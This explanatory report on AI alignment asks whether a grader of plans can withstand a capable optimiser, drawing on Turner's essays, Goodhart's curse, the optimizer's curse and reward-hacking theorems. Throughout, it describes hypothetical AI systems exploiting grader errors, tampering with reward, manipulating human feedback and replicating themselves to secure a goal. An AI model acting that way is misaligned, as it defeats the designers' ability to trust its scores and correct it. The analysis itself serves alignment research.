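# Whether a Grader of Plans Can Resist a Capable Optimiser, and What This Means for AI Alignment

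## What a grader of plans is and what robust means

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Many alignment proposals divide the work between two processes. An *actor* proposes plans, a *grader* gives each plan a score, and the system carries out a plan that scored well. A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent could carry out, or a description of one. A grader can be anything that takes in plans and returns scores, such as a formula, a trained neural network or a person.

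The arrangement appeals to designers because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI agents on learned graders, compares this to the computer science problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known algorithms take exponentially long to find such a trip in the worst case, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

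Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, criticised the arrangement in a series of online essays in late 2022. In his example, designers want an AI to make an enormous number of diamonds, so they build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan would lead to, and they train an actor to propose plans that this grader scores highly. Alignment researchers call finding a good enough grader "outer alignment" and getting the actor to aim at high scores "inner alignment". Turner argues that an actor which aims at high scores will look for any plan that gets one, including plans whose scores are wrong. His follow-up, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". These are separate claims, since a robust grader could be extremely hard to build and still be necessary.

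*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* had already asked whether designers could in practice stop agents from exploiting a learned grader's errors, and had said this problem might be the greatest weakness of its own approach. Turner added an unqualified prediction that they could not, and advised them to stop trying.

### How many plans there are

An agent that can take any of 10 actions at each of 50 steps has 10⁵⁰ possible plans. A computer that graded a billion billion plans every second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years to grade them all, more than two hundred trillion times the age of the universe. This is a small plan space. If a plan is instead written as 300 words drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 10⁹⁰⁰ possible plans. The grader has to give every one of them a score, even though nearly all are gibberish.

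When numbers are this large, spot checks guarantee almost nothing. Suppose a grader badly overrates one plan in every 10²⁰, and its designers test it on a billion plans drawn at random. The chance that they find even one bad case is about one in a hundred billion, so the grader will almost certainly pass, and 10³⁰ badly overrated plans will remain. These plans matter little if the actor also draws at random, because it would almost never pick one, but an actor that searches for high scores might.

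### Three senses of robust

Write V(p) for the true value of a plan p, meaning how good the plan would be by the designers' intentions, and G(p) for its grade on the same scale. A robust grader is one whose high scores go only to good plans, and there are at least three ways to make that exact:

- (a) The grade is nearly right everywhere: for every plan p, G(p) differs from V(p) by at most ε.
- (b) A high grade is a guarantee: every plan with G(p) ≥ g has V(p) ≥ v.
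- (c) A high grade is a guarantee within reach: the condition in (b) holds for every plan that an optimiser with stated means can find.

The "stated means" in (c) include the number of plans the optimiser may submit, its computing time, and whether it can read the grader's code. If the search involves chance, "can find" means "finds with probability above a small stated threshold".

Sense (a) implies sense (b) with v = g − ε. If a plan's grade is at least g and exceeds the plan's true value by at most ε, then the true value is at least g − ε. Sense (b) implies sense (c) because a guarantee that covers every plan also covers the findable ones.

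Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose a diamond grader counts correctly for simple plans and gives zero to any plan too complicated for it to follow. Its high grades are all trustworthy, so (b) holds. But it also gives zero to an intricate plan that would yield a million diamonds, so that grade is off by a million and (a) fails. For the other case, suppose one ruinous plan, placed at random among the 10⁵⁰, gets the top grade, and every other high grade is sound. An optimiser that can submit a trillion plans and sees only their scores, with no hint of where the bad one is, has at most a 10⁻³⁸ chance of finding it, so the grader is robust in sense (c) but not in sense (b).

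Sense (a) gives a guarantee that the weaker senses do not. If the actor picks the plan with the highest grade, that plan's true value is at most 2ε below the best available, because its grade can be up to ε too high and the grade of the truly best plan up to ε too low. So a grader that is accurate everywhere is safe to optimise as hard as anyone likes, and doing so finds a plan nearly as good as the best. Sense (a) is the most anyone could ask of a grader, and more than safety requires.

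Sense (c) is closer to what a designer needs. As one commenter on Turner's essays pointed out, a grader with errors will do if the agent cannot exploit them. But (c) describes a grader paired with a particular optimiser. If the optimiser in the last example had the grader's source code, it might be able to work out where the ruinous plan is without submitting anything. The grader would then no longer be robust, even though it had not changed. Such a guarantee can lapse as actors improve, so anyone making a claim of type (c) has to say what the grader is robust against.

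### Robust graders that are no use

Taken literally, the claim that no robust grader exists is false. A grader that gives every plan a zero is robust in sense (b) for any passing mark above zero, since no plan passes. A slightly less trivial grader accepts only one plan, which its designers already know to be good. A reader suggested an example to Turner in which sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exactly specified way scores 1 and everything else scores 0. An actor that searches all 10⁵⁰ plans for the top score will choose the gum-chewing plan.

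A commenter proposed a more ambitious version. Let the grader be an idealised, very wise simulation of humanity. The simulation works out which program it would recommend that an AI run, and then gives a 1 only to the plan "run this program and shut down", by matching the text. No cleverness on the actor's part can fool a text match. (Turner's tentative answer was that the simulation would probably also have to understand the actor's situation to know what the text would do when run, and then the protection goes.)

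Turner concedes that safe graders exist as mathematical functions. He doubts that anyone knows how to build one that leads a planner searching over real-world plans to a plan that does what the designers wanted and that they could not have specified themselves. The second condition excludes a grader that only checks plans against an approved list. Such a grader has no judgement to fool, but the designers could have carried out the plan on the list without the actor.

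So the open question is whether a grader can be both robust and useful, where a useful grader gives high grades to some good plans its designers could not have written. The more unfamiliar plans a grader accepts, the more it has to rely on judgement, which can be wrong in cases nobody has checked.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an input, found by search, that the grader scores far above its true value. For a classifier, which assigns labels, it is an input that the classifier labels wrongly. The term comes from image recognition. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) applied it to ordinary pictures with small changes, chosen to cause the most error, that lead a network to a confident wrong answer.

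An experiment from the same year is closer to plan grading, because its search did not have to stay near an ordinary picture. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, took AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and used an evolutionary program to generate images for it. The program mutated an image at random, showed the result to the network, and kept it if it scored higher in some category than any earlier image. After 5,000 generations the median score across categories was about 88%, similar to what natural photographs receive, and many images scored 99.99% or more. The images were patterns that people could not recognise. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal. The search had to produce only the features the network used to tell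 a category from the others.

The experiment also shows how much robustness in sense (c) depends on the optimiser. When Nguyen and colleagues had the program mutate pixels one by one, instead of using an encoding that favours regular patterns, the median score reached only about 22% after 20,000 generations. For 45 categories, the search still found images that scored 99% or higher. The network was the same in both runs, but most of its categories looked fairly secure against the weaker search.

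Researchers have since trained image classifiers that resist small adversarial changes much better, but these classifiers are less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that the ten most robust models on each of its test tracks were between 4.6 and 15.1 percentage points less accurate on such pictures than the median ordinary model. The loss matters, but these classifiers are still far from the grader that rejects everything.

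### Exploiting a grader and tampering with it

An agent exploits a grader when the grader works as designed but misjudges the agent's plan. For example, a grader that cannot tell glass from diamonds might give a record score to a plan that fills a warehouse with cut glass. If the agent instead overwrites the file that stores the score, it is tampering, because the score no longer depends on the grader's judgement. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* calls these "reward gaming" and "reward tampering", and lists adversarial inputs as one source of reward gaming.

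Tampering and gaming call for different repairs. Designers can guard against tampering by securing the software, the hardware and the feedback that trains the grader. They can also change how the agent plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), which excludes gaming from its definition of tampering, discusses agents that judge possible futures by their current reward function. For such an agent, a plan to install a more generous grader scores no higher, because the current grader evaluates the resulting world and detects no more diamonds in it.

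That repair does nothing about the glass. The present grader overrates the warehouse plan and will go on overrating it. Turner's argument concerns only this kind of failure, and his grader can be a mathematical function from plans to numbers, with no file to overwrite. An actor that writes plans for a grader also has more freedom than an agent in a game or a robot in a room. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that an agent generally has to bring about the right observations in its environment before it can feed its reward model an adversarial input. An actor that writes plans can write that input directly.

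Exploiting a grader is harder to distinguish from tampering with it when the grader is human. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) calls it "feedback gaming" when language models manipulate users into giving favourable feedback. It reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changing what the user prefers, but acknowledges that the mathematics allows either description. On that usage, a plan whose wording misleads its reader exploits the grader, while a campaign that alters the reader's values counts as tampering.

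### Training signal or aim

Designers can use a grader without building an agent that aims for high grades. Suppose they reward a network with +1 whenever the robot it controls touches a diamond. Each reward adjusts the network's parameters, but the trained network might aim at diamonds, shiny objects, or the +1 itself.

Turner calls it *grader-optimisation* when an agent's main or only aim is a high output from the grader, and he objects to designs meant to produce such an agent. He contrasts this agent with what this report calls a *values-executing* agent, which chooses plans because it expects them to bring about the thing it values. Both may score plans. A man who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun has used a grader, but his aim is a good day. He would be a grader-optimiser if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the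 plan he would rate as most fun.

The distinction is sound, but graders used in training can still be exploited, because training is itself a search for whatever scores well. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces a 2018 result from Atari games in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. The agent does not need any notion of the reward model for this to happen, let alone to aim at its output. However, a grader used only in training is exposed to a search as strong as the training process, and its designers can correct it when they notice an error, whereas a grader that an agent aims at is exposed to every search the agent can run, for as long as the agent runs.

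## The argument that a strong planner will find any grader's errors

Turner's argument has four steps:

- There are exponentially many possible plans, and the grader has to score any that the actor submits.
- Grading a plan for the real world is not a crisp formal test, like checking a chess position for checkmate.
- So the grader gives some bad plans very high scores.
- The actor wants high scores and is clever enough to find those plans.

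If all of this holds, the system ends up carrying out a plan that the grader has misjudged. Turner does not claim to have proved this. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* he says he is 95% confident that graders meant to serve as an AI's objective will have adversarial inputs, whose scores have nothing to do with what the designers wanted to measure. The existence of such inputs counts against sense (b) of robustness, where a high grade is a guarantee for every possible plan. Elsewhere he is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an intelligent actor, and he lowers the figure only to about 90% if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. This second claim counts against sense (c), robustness against a stated optimiser. All of these figures are his subjective estimates.

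### Large numbers and loose criteria

A large plan space does not by itself make a grader err. There are more chess positions than anyone could list, yet a short program can correctly check whether any one of them is checkmate. That program is robust in sense (a), so no search will find a position it misclassifies. Turner accepts this, and says that because an algorithm can check chess's win condition, designers can simply reward a network for winning.

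The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that real-world grading is not crisp. The number of plans matters because designers cannot make up for a loose criterion by checking every plan themselves.

### Three graders for diamonds

Turner describes three candidate graders for the diamond task and says how a search through all plans would defeat each of them.

One grader Turner considers is a panel of people with enhanced abilities, who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce over the next century and write down their answer. Turner says that people are not secure systems, and that among exponentially many plans there is one that impairs the whole panel, so that they stop early and write down a huge number. He gives no example of such a plan, and it would be unreasonable to expect one. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai replied that he would leave the plan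 unread for 4,999 years while he carefully improved himself and his AI helpers, and would return an error code if he still did not feel safe grading it. Turner answered that any function that is not perfectly robust gets hacked.

That answer overlooks panels that refuse to grade strange plans. Such a panel could be robust in sense (b), though it might also refuse most of the plans worth having.

Another candidate is a formula that counts the diamond crystals in the system's prediction of the world in 100 years. The easiest way to get a high count may be to have many diamonds at that moment but not afterwards. The predictions will also be wrong for some plans, and a search for the highest count favours plans for which they overestimate the number of diamonds. Finally, the code that recognises crystals probably uses a flawed definition, which something other than diamonds fits better than diamonds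 do.

The last candidate replaces the formula with a learned concept of diamond, much like a person's, and scores a plan by how strongly its predicted outcome activates the concept. The search then selects the outcome that activates the concept most, which Turner expects will not be a diamond. He has better evidence for this claim, because Nguyen and colleagues had found images that strongly activated most of AlexNet's categories without depicting them. But AlexNet's concepts were much cruder than a person's, so this result does not show whether a better concept would have the same flaw.

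### Why the search goes to the errors

Turner's worry about search has a longer history. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of the early material on alignment for Arbital, an online encyclopaedia. Its entry *Goodhart's Curse* argues that a powerful agent optimising a proxy U for the true values V will tend to end up where U is higher than V. This can happen without any ill will, because the agent looks for plans with high U, and the plans that U overrates are over-represented among them.

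The entry gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are typically off by about $2. The other five lose $20 each, and the estimates are typically off by about $100. Every estimate is right on average, but an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will pick a losing one about nine times in ten. The search favours options that the grader estimates inaccurately, and the effect grows as the agent considers more options.

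This is only a tendency. Arbital concedes that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for it, and credits the mathematician Scott Garrabrant with a case in which it does little harm. If the proxy and the true value are positively correlated and follow a joint normal distribution, the option with the highest proxy score still has the highest expected true value and will probably be very good. An error also changes the choice only if it lifts a bad plan's score above that of the best honest plan. If the best honest plan scores 10 and the highest-scoring bad plan scores 9, the actor will carry out the honest one.

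Yudkowsky, in *Edge instantiation* (2016), gives a reason to expect large errors among the plans a grader scores highest. The solution that maximises a score is usually extreme, and the score's designers have thought least about what they meant in extreme cases. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, had suggested training AIs to make people smile. Yudkowsky replied that the real maximum would be a universe tiled with microscopic smiley faces, because the smaller each face is, the more faces fit. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's general point that when an optimiser maximises some features of a solution, the unconstrained features tend to go to extreme values.

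If this is right, designers cannot rely on a grader's errors being rare. In the smiley-face case, a grader could be correct about every face anyone has ever seen and still give its top score to something worthless. The argument counts directly against sense (b), and also against sense (c) once the actor can make microscopic faces.

Stuart Armstrong made a related argument in 2014 about choosing among whole futures. He called a future a "siren world" if it looks wonderful on every feature an inspector examines but is actually horrible. Few futures are truly excellent, and one built to look excellent may outscore all of them, so a more thorough search can make the choice worse. This can happen even with a careful and honest inspector, as long as there are some features the inspector does not check.

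### Settling for a good enough score

An obvious remedy, capping the score, still leaves an agent that maximises its expected score with a reason to keep optimising. Yudkowsky considers an agent told to fill a cauldron, with a score of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Flooding the building earns no extra credit, but the agent still gains by raising the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, and it might do that by building copies of itself to keep refilling the cauldron.

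The designers could instead have the system pick at random among all plans that pass. Turner argues against this by counting plans. Suppose that, in the earlier space of ten actions at each of 50 steps, one way to trick the grader requires particular actions at 15 steps and another requires them at 25. The shorter trick leaves 35 steps free and so appears in 10³⁵ plans, while the longer one appears in 10²⁵. A random choice is ten billion times as likely to include the shorter trick. Turner suspects that building a second superintelligence and instructing it to persuade the grader might take fewer steps than persuading the grader directly. In that case, most of the plans that trick the grader would involve building one.

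The count also favours honest plans, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. If a plan that really makes diamonds dictates only ten steps and also passes the grader, versions of it will outnumber versions of both tricks. The argument therefore works only if tricking the grader takes fewer dictated steps than doing the job. That seems likely for very ambitious jobs but unlikely for filling a cauldron. Turner grants that if scores have a ceiling, some good plans may reach it, but he thinks many bad ones will too.

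### Simple goals and complex ones

Turner thinks that grading diamond-making is not much easier than grading whether the world is going well, even though human values are complicated. He says that a superintelligent actor searching a large space of real-world plans would exploit the grader whether the goal was producing diamonds, petting dogs, planting flowers, moving a single strawberry or playing tic-tac-toe. He infers that grading has a high minimum difficulty whatever the goal, and that this difficulty does not come from the goals.

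Tic-tac-toe belongs on this list because Turner's grader scores plans for getting a game played in the world, so it has to judge whether a plan would lead to a game of tic-tac-toe at all. Grading board positions alone would be easy, since the nine squares can be filled in only 19,683 ways.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from nearly the opposite premise. He says that edge instantiation assumes complex values. If what people want were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring plan would be the one they wanted, however extreme it looked. The two positions can be reconciled, because a goal can be simple to define and hard to detect. A diamond can be defined in one line as carbon in a particular crystal lattice, but recognising that lattice in a learned model's predictions about the next century is hard. Yudkowsky's flooded workplace is also a different failure from Turner's false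 diamonds, because the cauldron really is full and the grader's error is to leave the flooded floor out of the score.

Turner argues that grading is hard even when the goal is simple. His evidence is that alignment researchers had looked for a safe objective for making diamonds, and for duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing else, and had found neither. A reader objected that hardly anyone had worked on the problem. The failures could also have another explanation, since each of these goals requires the system to predict the physical world and recognise particular things in it, which would be hard even without a grader. So the simple goals do show that the complexity of human values is not the only obstacle, but they don't show that the remaining difficulty lies in grading.

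### Robust enough

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, disputes the inference from "the grader has errors" to "the actor will exploit them". He made the reply mentioned earlier, that a grader with errors is good enough if the agent cannot exploit them. He thinks intuition misleads people because they picture a brilliant actor and a dim grader, when they should picture a grader too intelligent for that actor to trick.

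Shah also questions how little information Turner's grader gets. Suppose the plan is to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. A grader that reads only the plan may be unable to tell what the sequence does, even though the actor chose it for a reason. Shah would let the grader examine all the reasoning behind the plan, and even the actor's whole training history. He would also have it reject any plan that made the AI much more intelligent without improving the grader to match. Shah acknowledges that getting an overseer to know what the actor knows is an unsolved research problem, called informed oversight.

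Turner replied that overrating a single plan badly enough would almost always ruin everything "in the limit". That qualification matters because, in the limit, the actor finds every error, and senses (b) and (c) become the same. No actual actor can try 10⁵⁰ plans, so Shah is right that an error somewhere in the space does not make a design fail, unless the actor can find the error by studying the grader. The size of the plan space does not show whether it could.

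### Patches and graders that learn

Penalising a bad plan that designers notice has a high score may not help, according to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If the grader ranks plan X highest and a new penalty covers X, the next-best plan may be a near copy of X that the penalty just misses. When Yudkowsky applies this to the flooded workplace, the designers forbid the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total, so it uses its 50 kilograms to build other agents, which flood the workplace. Turner thinks a general alarm for suspicious plans would not help either, because an alarm that went off for every plan it should catch would already be a robust grader.

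Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks this argument is really an objection to simple graders that never change. A person choosing a plan also notices whether it seems "sketchy", and learns from mistakes. Byrnes imagines a grader made of a billion patterns, each with its own grade, which scores a plan by a weighted average of the grades of the patterns it resembles. The grader would still work without a few of its patterns. Turner attributed the disagreement to his own unclear writing, and added a note that he objects only to grader-optimisation.

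The note narrows what Turner is arguing against but does not refute Byrnes's point about graders. The billion patterns are a weaker answer, though, because averaging protects a grader against scattered errors, while an actor would look for a plan that causes errors in many patterns at once.

A grader that keeps learning is a more serious proposal, and Arbital considers a version of it. Suppose the designers define human values by a formula that refers to human brains. A young AI is unsure what the formula implies, so it listens when people say that killing the housecat is bad. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out that the formula, as written, gives the highest score to giving everyone heroin. After that, people shouting "stop" tell it nothing more about what the formula implies. The AI has learned what the formula implies, but this has not fixed the designers' mistake in writing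 it.

This is a good objection to using a grader that learns by a rule fixed at the start. It does not apply to a grader that the designers keep correcting, but that correction works only if they notice each error before the actor uses it to do serious damage.

### Judging and planning

The most common defence of graders is that judging a plan is easier than thinking of one. Turner agrees, other things being equal, but says the advantage disappears when the planner knows how the grader works and writes plans to defeat it. He suspects that a human-level grader would not withstand even a human-level actor. If someone knows you score plans by how many diamonds they would produce, and wants only a high score, an honest plan for producing diamonds is unlikely to be the best one for them to submit.

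Whether he is right depends again on how precise the test is. A program that checks whether a proposed round trip visits every point is just as reliable when a capable adversary proposes the trip, because nothing in the program can be misled. A person judging whether a business plan is sound can be. Comparing grading to checking formal solutions therefore assumes the point in dispute, which is whether the grader can be misled.

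Designers could improve the grader along with the actor, so that at every stage the current actor cannot exploit the current grader. This requires robustness in sense (c) at each stage. Turner calls the requirement onerous because the grader has to be right about every plan the actor has become able to consider, and he sees no reason why making both more intelligent should favour the grader.

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, questioned this argument in a discussion in December 2022. Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture had described a scenario in which human supervisors with AI assistants learn to judge plans that reach one day ahead. The planning AI then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous, and the supervisors approve it. Christiano asked how the planner had learned to plan years ahead without ever carrying out such plans. Whatever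 the answer, he said, he would try to show that the supervising AI could learn in the same way.

His design offers some support for this. The planner and the supervisor are two parts of one network and see the same data. Training rewards the planner for plans that assisted humans approve of, and the supervisor for answering their questions accurately. Alfour suggested that the planner might learn new methods by acting in the world, but the supervisor would see the results too. Christiano did allow for a gap between the two, and his own research concerned cases where the supervisor's answers fail to use something the planner implicitly understands.

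Christiano's question is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that planners will generalise and supervisors will not. It is less effective against Turner, who expects graders to fail even when they are smarter than the actor, because the actor chooses which plan they see and needs to find only one of their mistakes. But Turner does not explain why skill at finding mistakes should grow faster than skill at avoiding them. Neither he nor Christiano estimates how fast either skill grows, and sense (c) depends on the difference between the two rates.

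### Whether to build the contest at all

Turner has a further objection, which would apply even if the grader withstood the planner. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* proposes that designers of advanced AI should never set the system and its operators against each other. If an AI has an off-switch, they should ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist before they ask how to guard it. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* applies the principle to search. Designers should not run a search that would cause harm if it succeeded, and ensuring that it finds nothing is only a second line of defence.

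A design that pairs an actor that wants high grades with a grader that tries not to be tricked breaks this rule. Dai pointed out that charitable funders face a similar contest. Applicants write proposals to win them over, and funders respond by scrutinising proposals more carefully, but nobody concludes from this that grant-making is doomed. Turner answered that funders have no choice because the applicants already exist, whereas someone designing a system from scratch would be foolish to include such applicants. That is a reason to look for another design, but it doesn't settle whether careful scrutiny would work.

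## Theorems on choosing plans by an imperfect score

Decision analysts have proved a version of the claim that a search for high scores favours a grader's errors. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that when someone estimates the values of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, that option turns out worse on average than its estimate. This happens even if the estimates as a whole are neither too high nor too low.

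Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let c be the option with the highest score and b the option that is truly best. Then

G(c) − V(c) ≥ G(c) − V(b) ≥ G(b) − V(b).

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as c, and the second because c has the highest score. So the grader overrates c by at least as much as it overrates b. Because b was not picked for its score, the grader's average error on b is zero if its estimates are unbiased, and its average error on c is therefore zero or more.

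The effect grows with the number of options. If all of them are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 on average when there are three options and by 1.54 when there are ten. The effect shrinks when the options differ in value, because the best one then tends to get the highest score. With three options whose values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser finds the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. (Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original paper's figure of 0.22, which came from a mistake in their simulation.) Errors that all the options share do less harm, since they raise or lower every score together.

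The plan with the highest score can be worth much less than its score and still be a good choice. Suppose an actor scores a million plans, and each score is the plan's true value plus an error, G = V + X. Value and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The highest score is then about 6.9 on average. Because value and error have the same spread, each makes up half of any given score on average, so the winning plan's true value is about 3.4. A random plan is worth 0 on average, and the most valuable of the million is worth about 4.9. The chance that the winner is worse than an average plan is only about one in a million.

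A stronger search improves the result. Over 10⁵⁰ plans, the top score would be about 21, of which about 10.6 would be real value. This is the joint normal case that Arbital credits to Garrabrant, and it shows that the number of plans alone does not make strong optimisation dangerous. The search method makes no difference either, because an actor that reads the grader's code and goes straight to the top-scoring plan ends up with the same plan as one that scores them all.

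### Errors with heavy tails

The result depends on how rare large errors are. A standard normal error exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ plans. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom also looks like a bell curve, but its tails are much fatter. Small errors are about as common as under the normal distribution, with half of all errors within 0.76 of zero instead of 0.67, but errors above 10 occur in about one plan in a thousand.

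Among a million plans, then, about a thousand have an error above 10, and they will usually outscore the best plan, whose true value is only about 4.9. The winner typically scores about 117, but its expected true value is about 0.03, so nearly all of its score is error and the search did little better than picking a plan at random. A weaker search would have done better, because plans that score 3 have an average true value of about 1.0, and plans that score 10 average about 0.4.

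Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that both outcomes are general. They model optimisation as a random choice among all plans that score at least t, and then raise t without limit. Value and error are independent in both theorems:

- **Heavy-tailed error.** Suppose V has a finite mean, and X is subexponential, meaning that Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) tends to 2 for two independent errors X₁ and X₂. Suppose also that tᵖ · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) tends to 0 for some p > 1. Then the expected true value of the plans that pass tends to E[V], the average over all plans.
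- **Light-tailed error.** Suppose Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) tends to 0, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit. Then the expected true value of the plans that pass grows without limit.

The subexponential condition roughly means that when the sum of two errors is huge, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. For the same reason, a huge score almost always comes from a huge error on an ordinary plan. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart" and prove similar results for training that penalises a model for straying from a base distribution.

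Errors with exponential tails fall between the two theorems. If the chance of an error above x shrinks by a factor of e each time x grows by 1, and true values are standard normal, the expected true value of the passing plans levels off at 1 as the passing score rises.

A finite set of plans cannot strictly have heavy-tailed errors, because its errors have a maximum. The theorems still matter for real graders if errors follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

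Kwa and colleagues looked for such a pattern in two open reward models, the networks that score a language model's outputs during training. They plotted the scores of tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a chatbot. Most of the plots looked light-tailed, but the one for the larger reward model on random tokens was ambiguous. A search guided by the larger model's internal gradients also found no enormous scores, but it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. The scores are evidence, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed too.

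If those errors were also independent of quality, stronger optimisation should keep improving the outputs. But in experiments with learned graders, quality has often eventually fallen. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality.

Without independence, light tails give no protection. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, values are standard normal, plans worth between −1 and 1 get normal errors with variance 4, and the grader is exactly right about every other plan. A very high score then nearly always belongs to a mediocre plan with a large error, because honest plans worth that much are far rarer. As the bar rises, the expected value of the passing plans tends to 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre plans, the ones worth nearly 1 need the least error to pass.)

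In Yudkowsky's smiley-face example, the grader's error depends on a plan's true value. The error is largest for the plans that push the measured feature furthest, and those plans are worth nothing. The theorems therefore replace a question about the size of the plan space with two questions about the grader, namely how often it makes huge errors and on which plans. Nobody knows the answer to either question for a new grader.

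### Marking the scores down

Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates with scepticism. The chooser first states a prior for how true values vary among the options, and how far the scores tend to miss those values. The chooser then uses Bayes' rule to turn each score into an expected true value, and takes the option with the highest. If the assumptions are right, the average disappointment is zero.

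With normal errors as in the first example, the adjustment halves every score. This correctly lowers the winner's score from 6.9 to 3.4, but the order doesn't change, so the same plan still wins. The adjustment can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. In Arbital's example of ten actions, the losing actions are usually chosen because the estimates of their value are typically off by $100. If the chooser knows this, and knows that the ten actions are worth −$5 on average with a standard deviation of $15, the adjustment lowers an estimate of $110 for an unreliable action to about −$2.50 and barely changes an estimate of $10 for a reliable one.

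With heavy-tailed errors, the adjustment also changes the choice. A plan that scores 117 has an expected true value of 0.03, so the chooser should take a plan that scores about 3 instead. This prevents the failure, but the chosen plan is worth only about 1 on average. The scores do not contain enough information to identify the plan worth 4.9.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, calls the solution "rather straightforward". Ben-Haim asks where the chooser is supposed to get the probabilities. This matters because the guarantee depends on the assumptions being right. If designers assume normal errors when the errors are heavy-tailed, they will halve the winner's score of 117 and expect a plan worth about 58, but get one worth about 0.03.

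Statisticians often estimate a prior from data with a hierarchical model. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler use such models, and so does a similar paper, published a year later, that the blogger co-wrote. But designers cannot separate value from error using scores alone. Scores with a standard deviation of 1.4 look the same whether value and error each have a standard deviation of 1, or the grader is perfect and value has a standard deviation of 1.4. To tell which is true, designers have to carry out some plans and see how they turn out.

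Even then, the results describe only the plans tested. An actor that aims at high scores may submit very different plans, among which large errors are much more common. An actor that aims at the adjusted score will also look for plans that the adjustment fails to mark down.

### Proxies that never reverse a ranking

A designer might give up on accurate scores and require only that a higher-scoring plan never be worse than a lower-scoring one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies this requirement in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect reward by trial and error. The agent learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The value of a policy, J(π), is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards usually counting for less.

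Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward and the true reward *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*. A proxy that gives every policy the same value is unhackable but useless. Ranking every policy exactly as the true reward does also makes a proxy unhackable, but then the designers have already captured the full ranking they wanted. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any other proxies are unhackable.

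"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" begins with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1, and the proxy assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable because no choice of rooms has a higher proxy value but a lower true value than another. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Rounding the rewards can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, assigning 1 to each is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, assigning 1 to each ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

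The proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. One policy always cleans only the kitchen, so its true value is 1 and its proxy value is 0. Another flips a coin and cleans the attic if it lands heads and nothing otherwise, so its true value and proxy value are both 0.5. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy value but lowers the true value.

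Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open subset, any proxy that is unhackable and not constant on the full set must rank all its policies exactly as the true reward does. A subset is open if every sufficiently small change to a policy in it gives another policy in it. The set of all policies, including those that act at random, contains such a subset.

A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and the rewards are the weights. If policies are plotted by these frequencies, those with the same value lie on a plane, and the planes for different values are parallel. If the proxy's planes are tilted relative to the true reward's, some small change of policy raises the proxy value and lowers the true value. If the two sets of planes are parallel, the reward functions rank policies in the same order or in opposite orders,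 or one of the functions is constant.

Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the set of policies whose value is within some small distance of the best possible also contains an open set. The same is true of the set of nearly deterministic policies.

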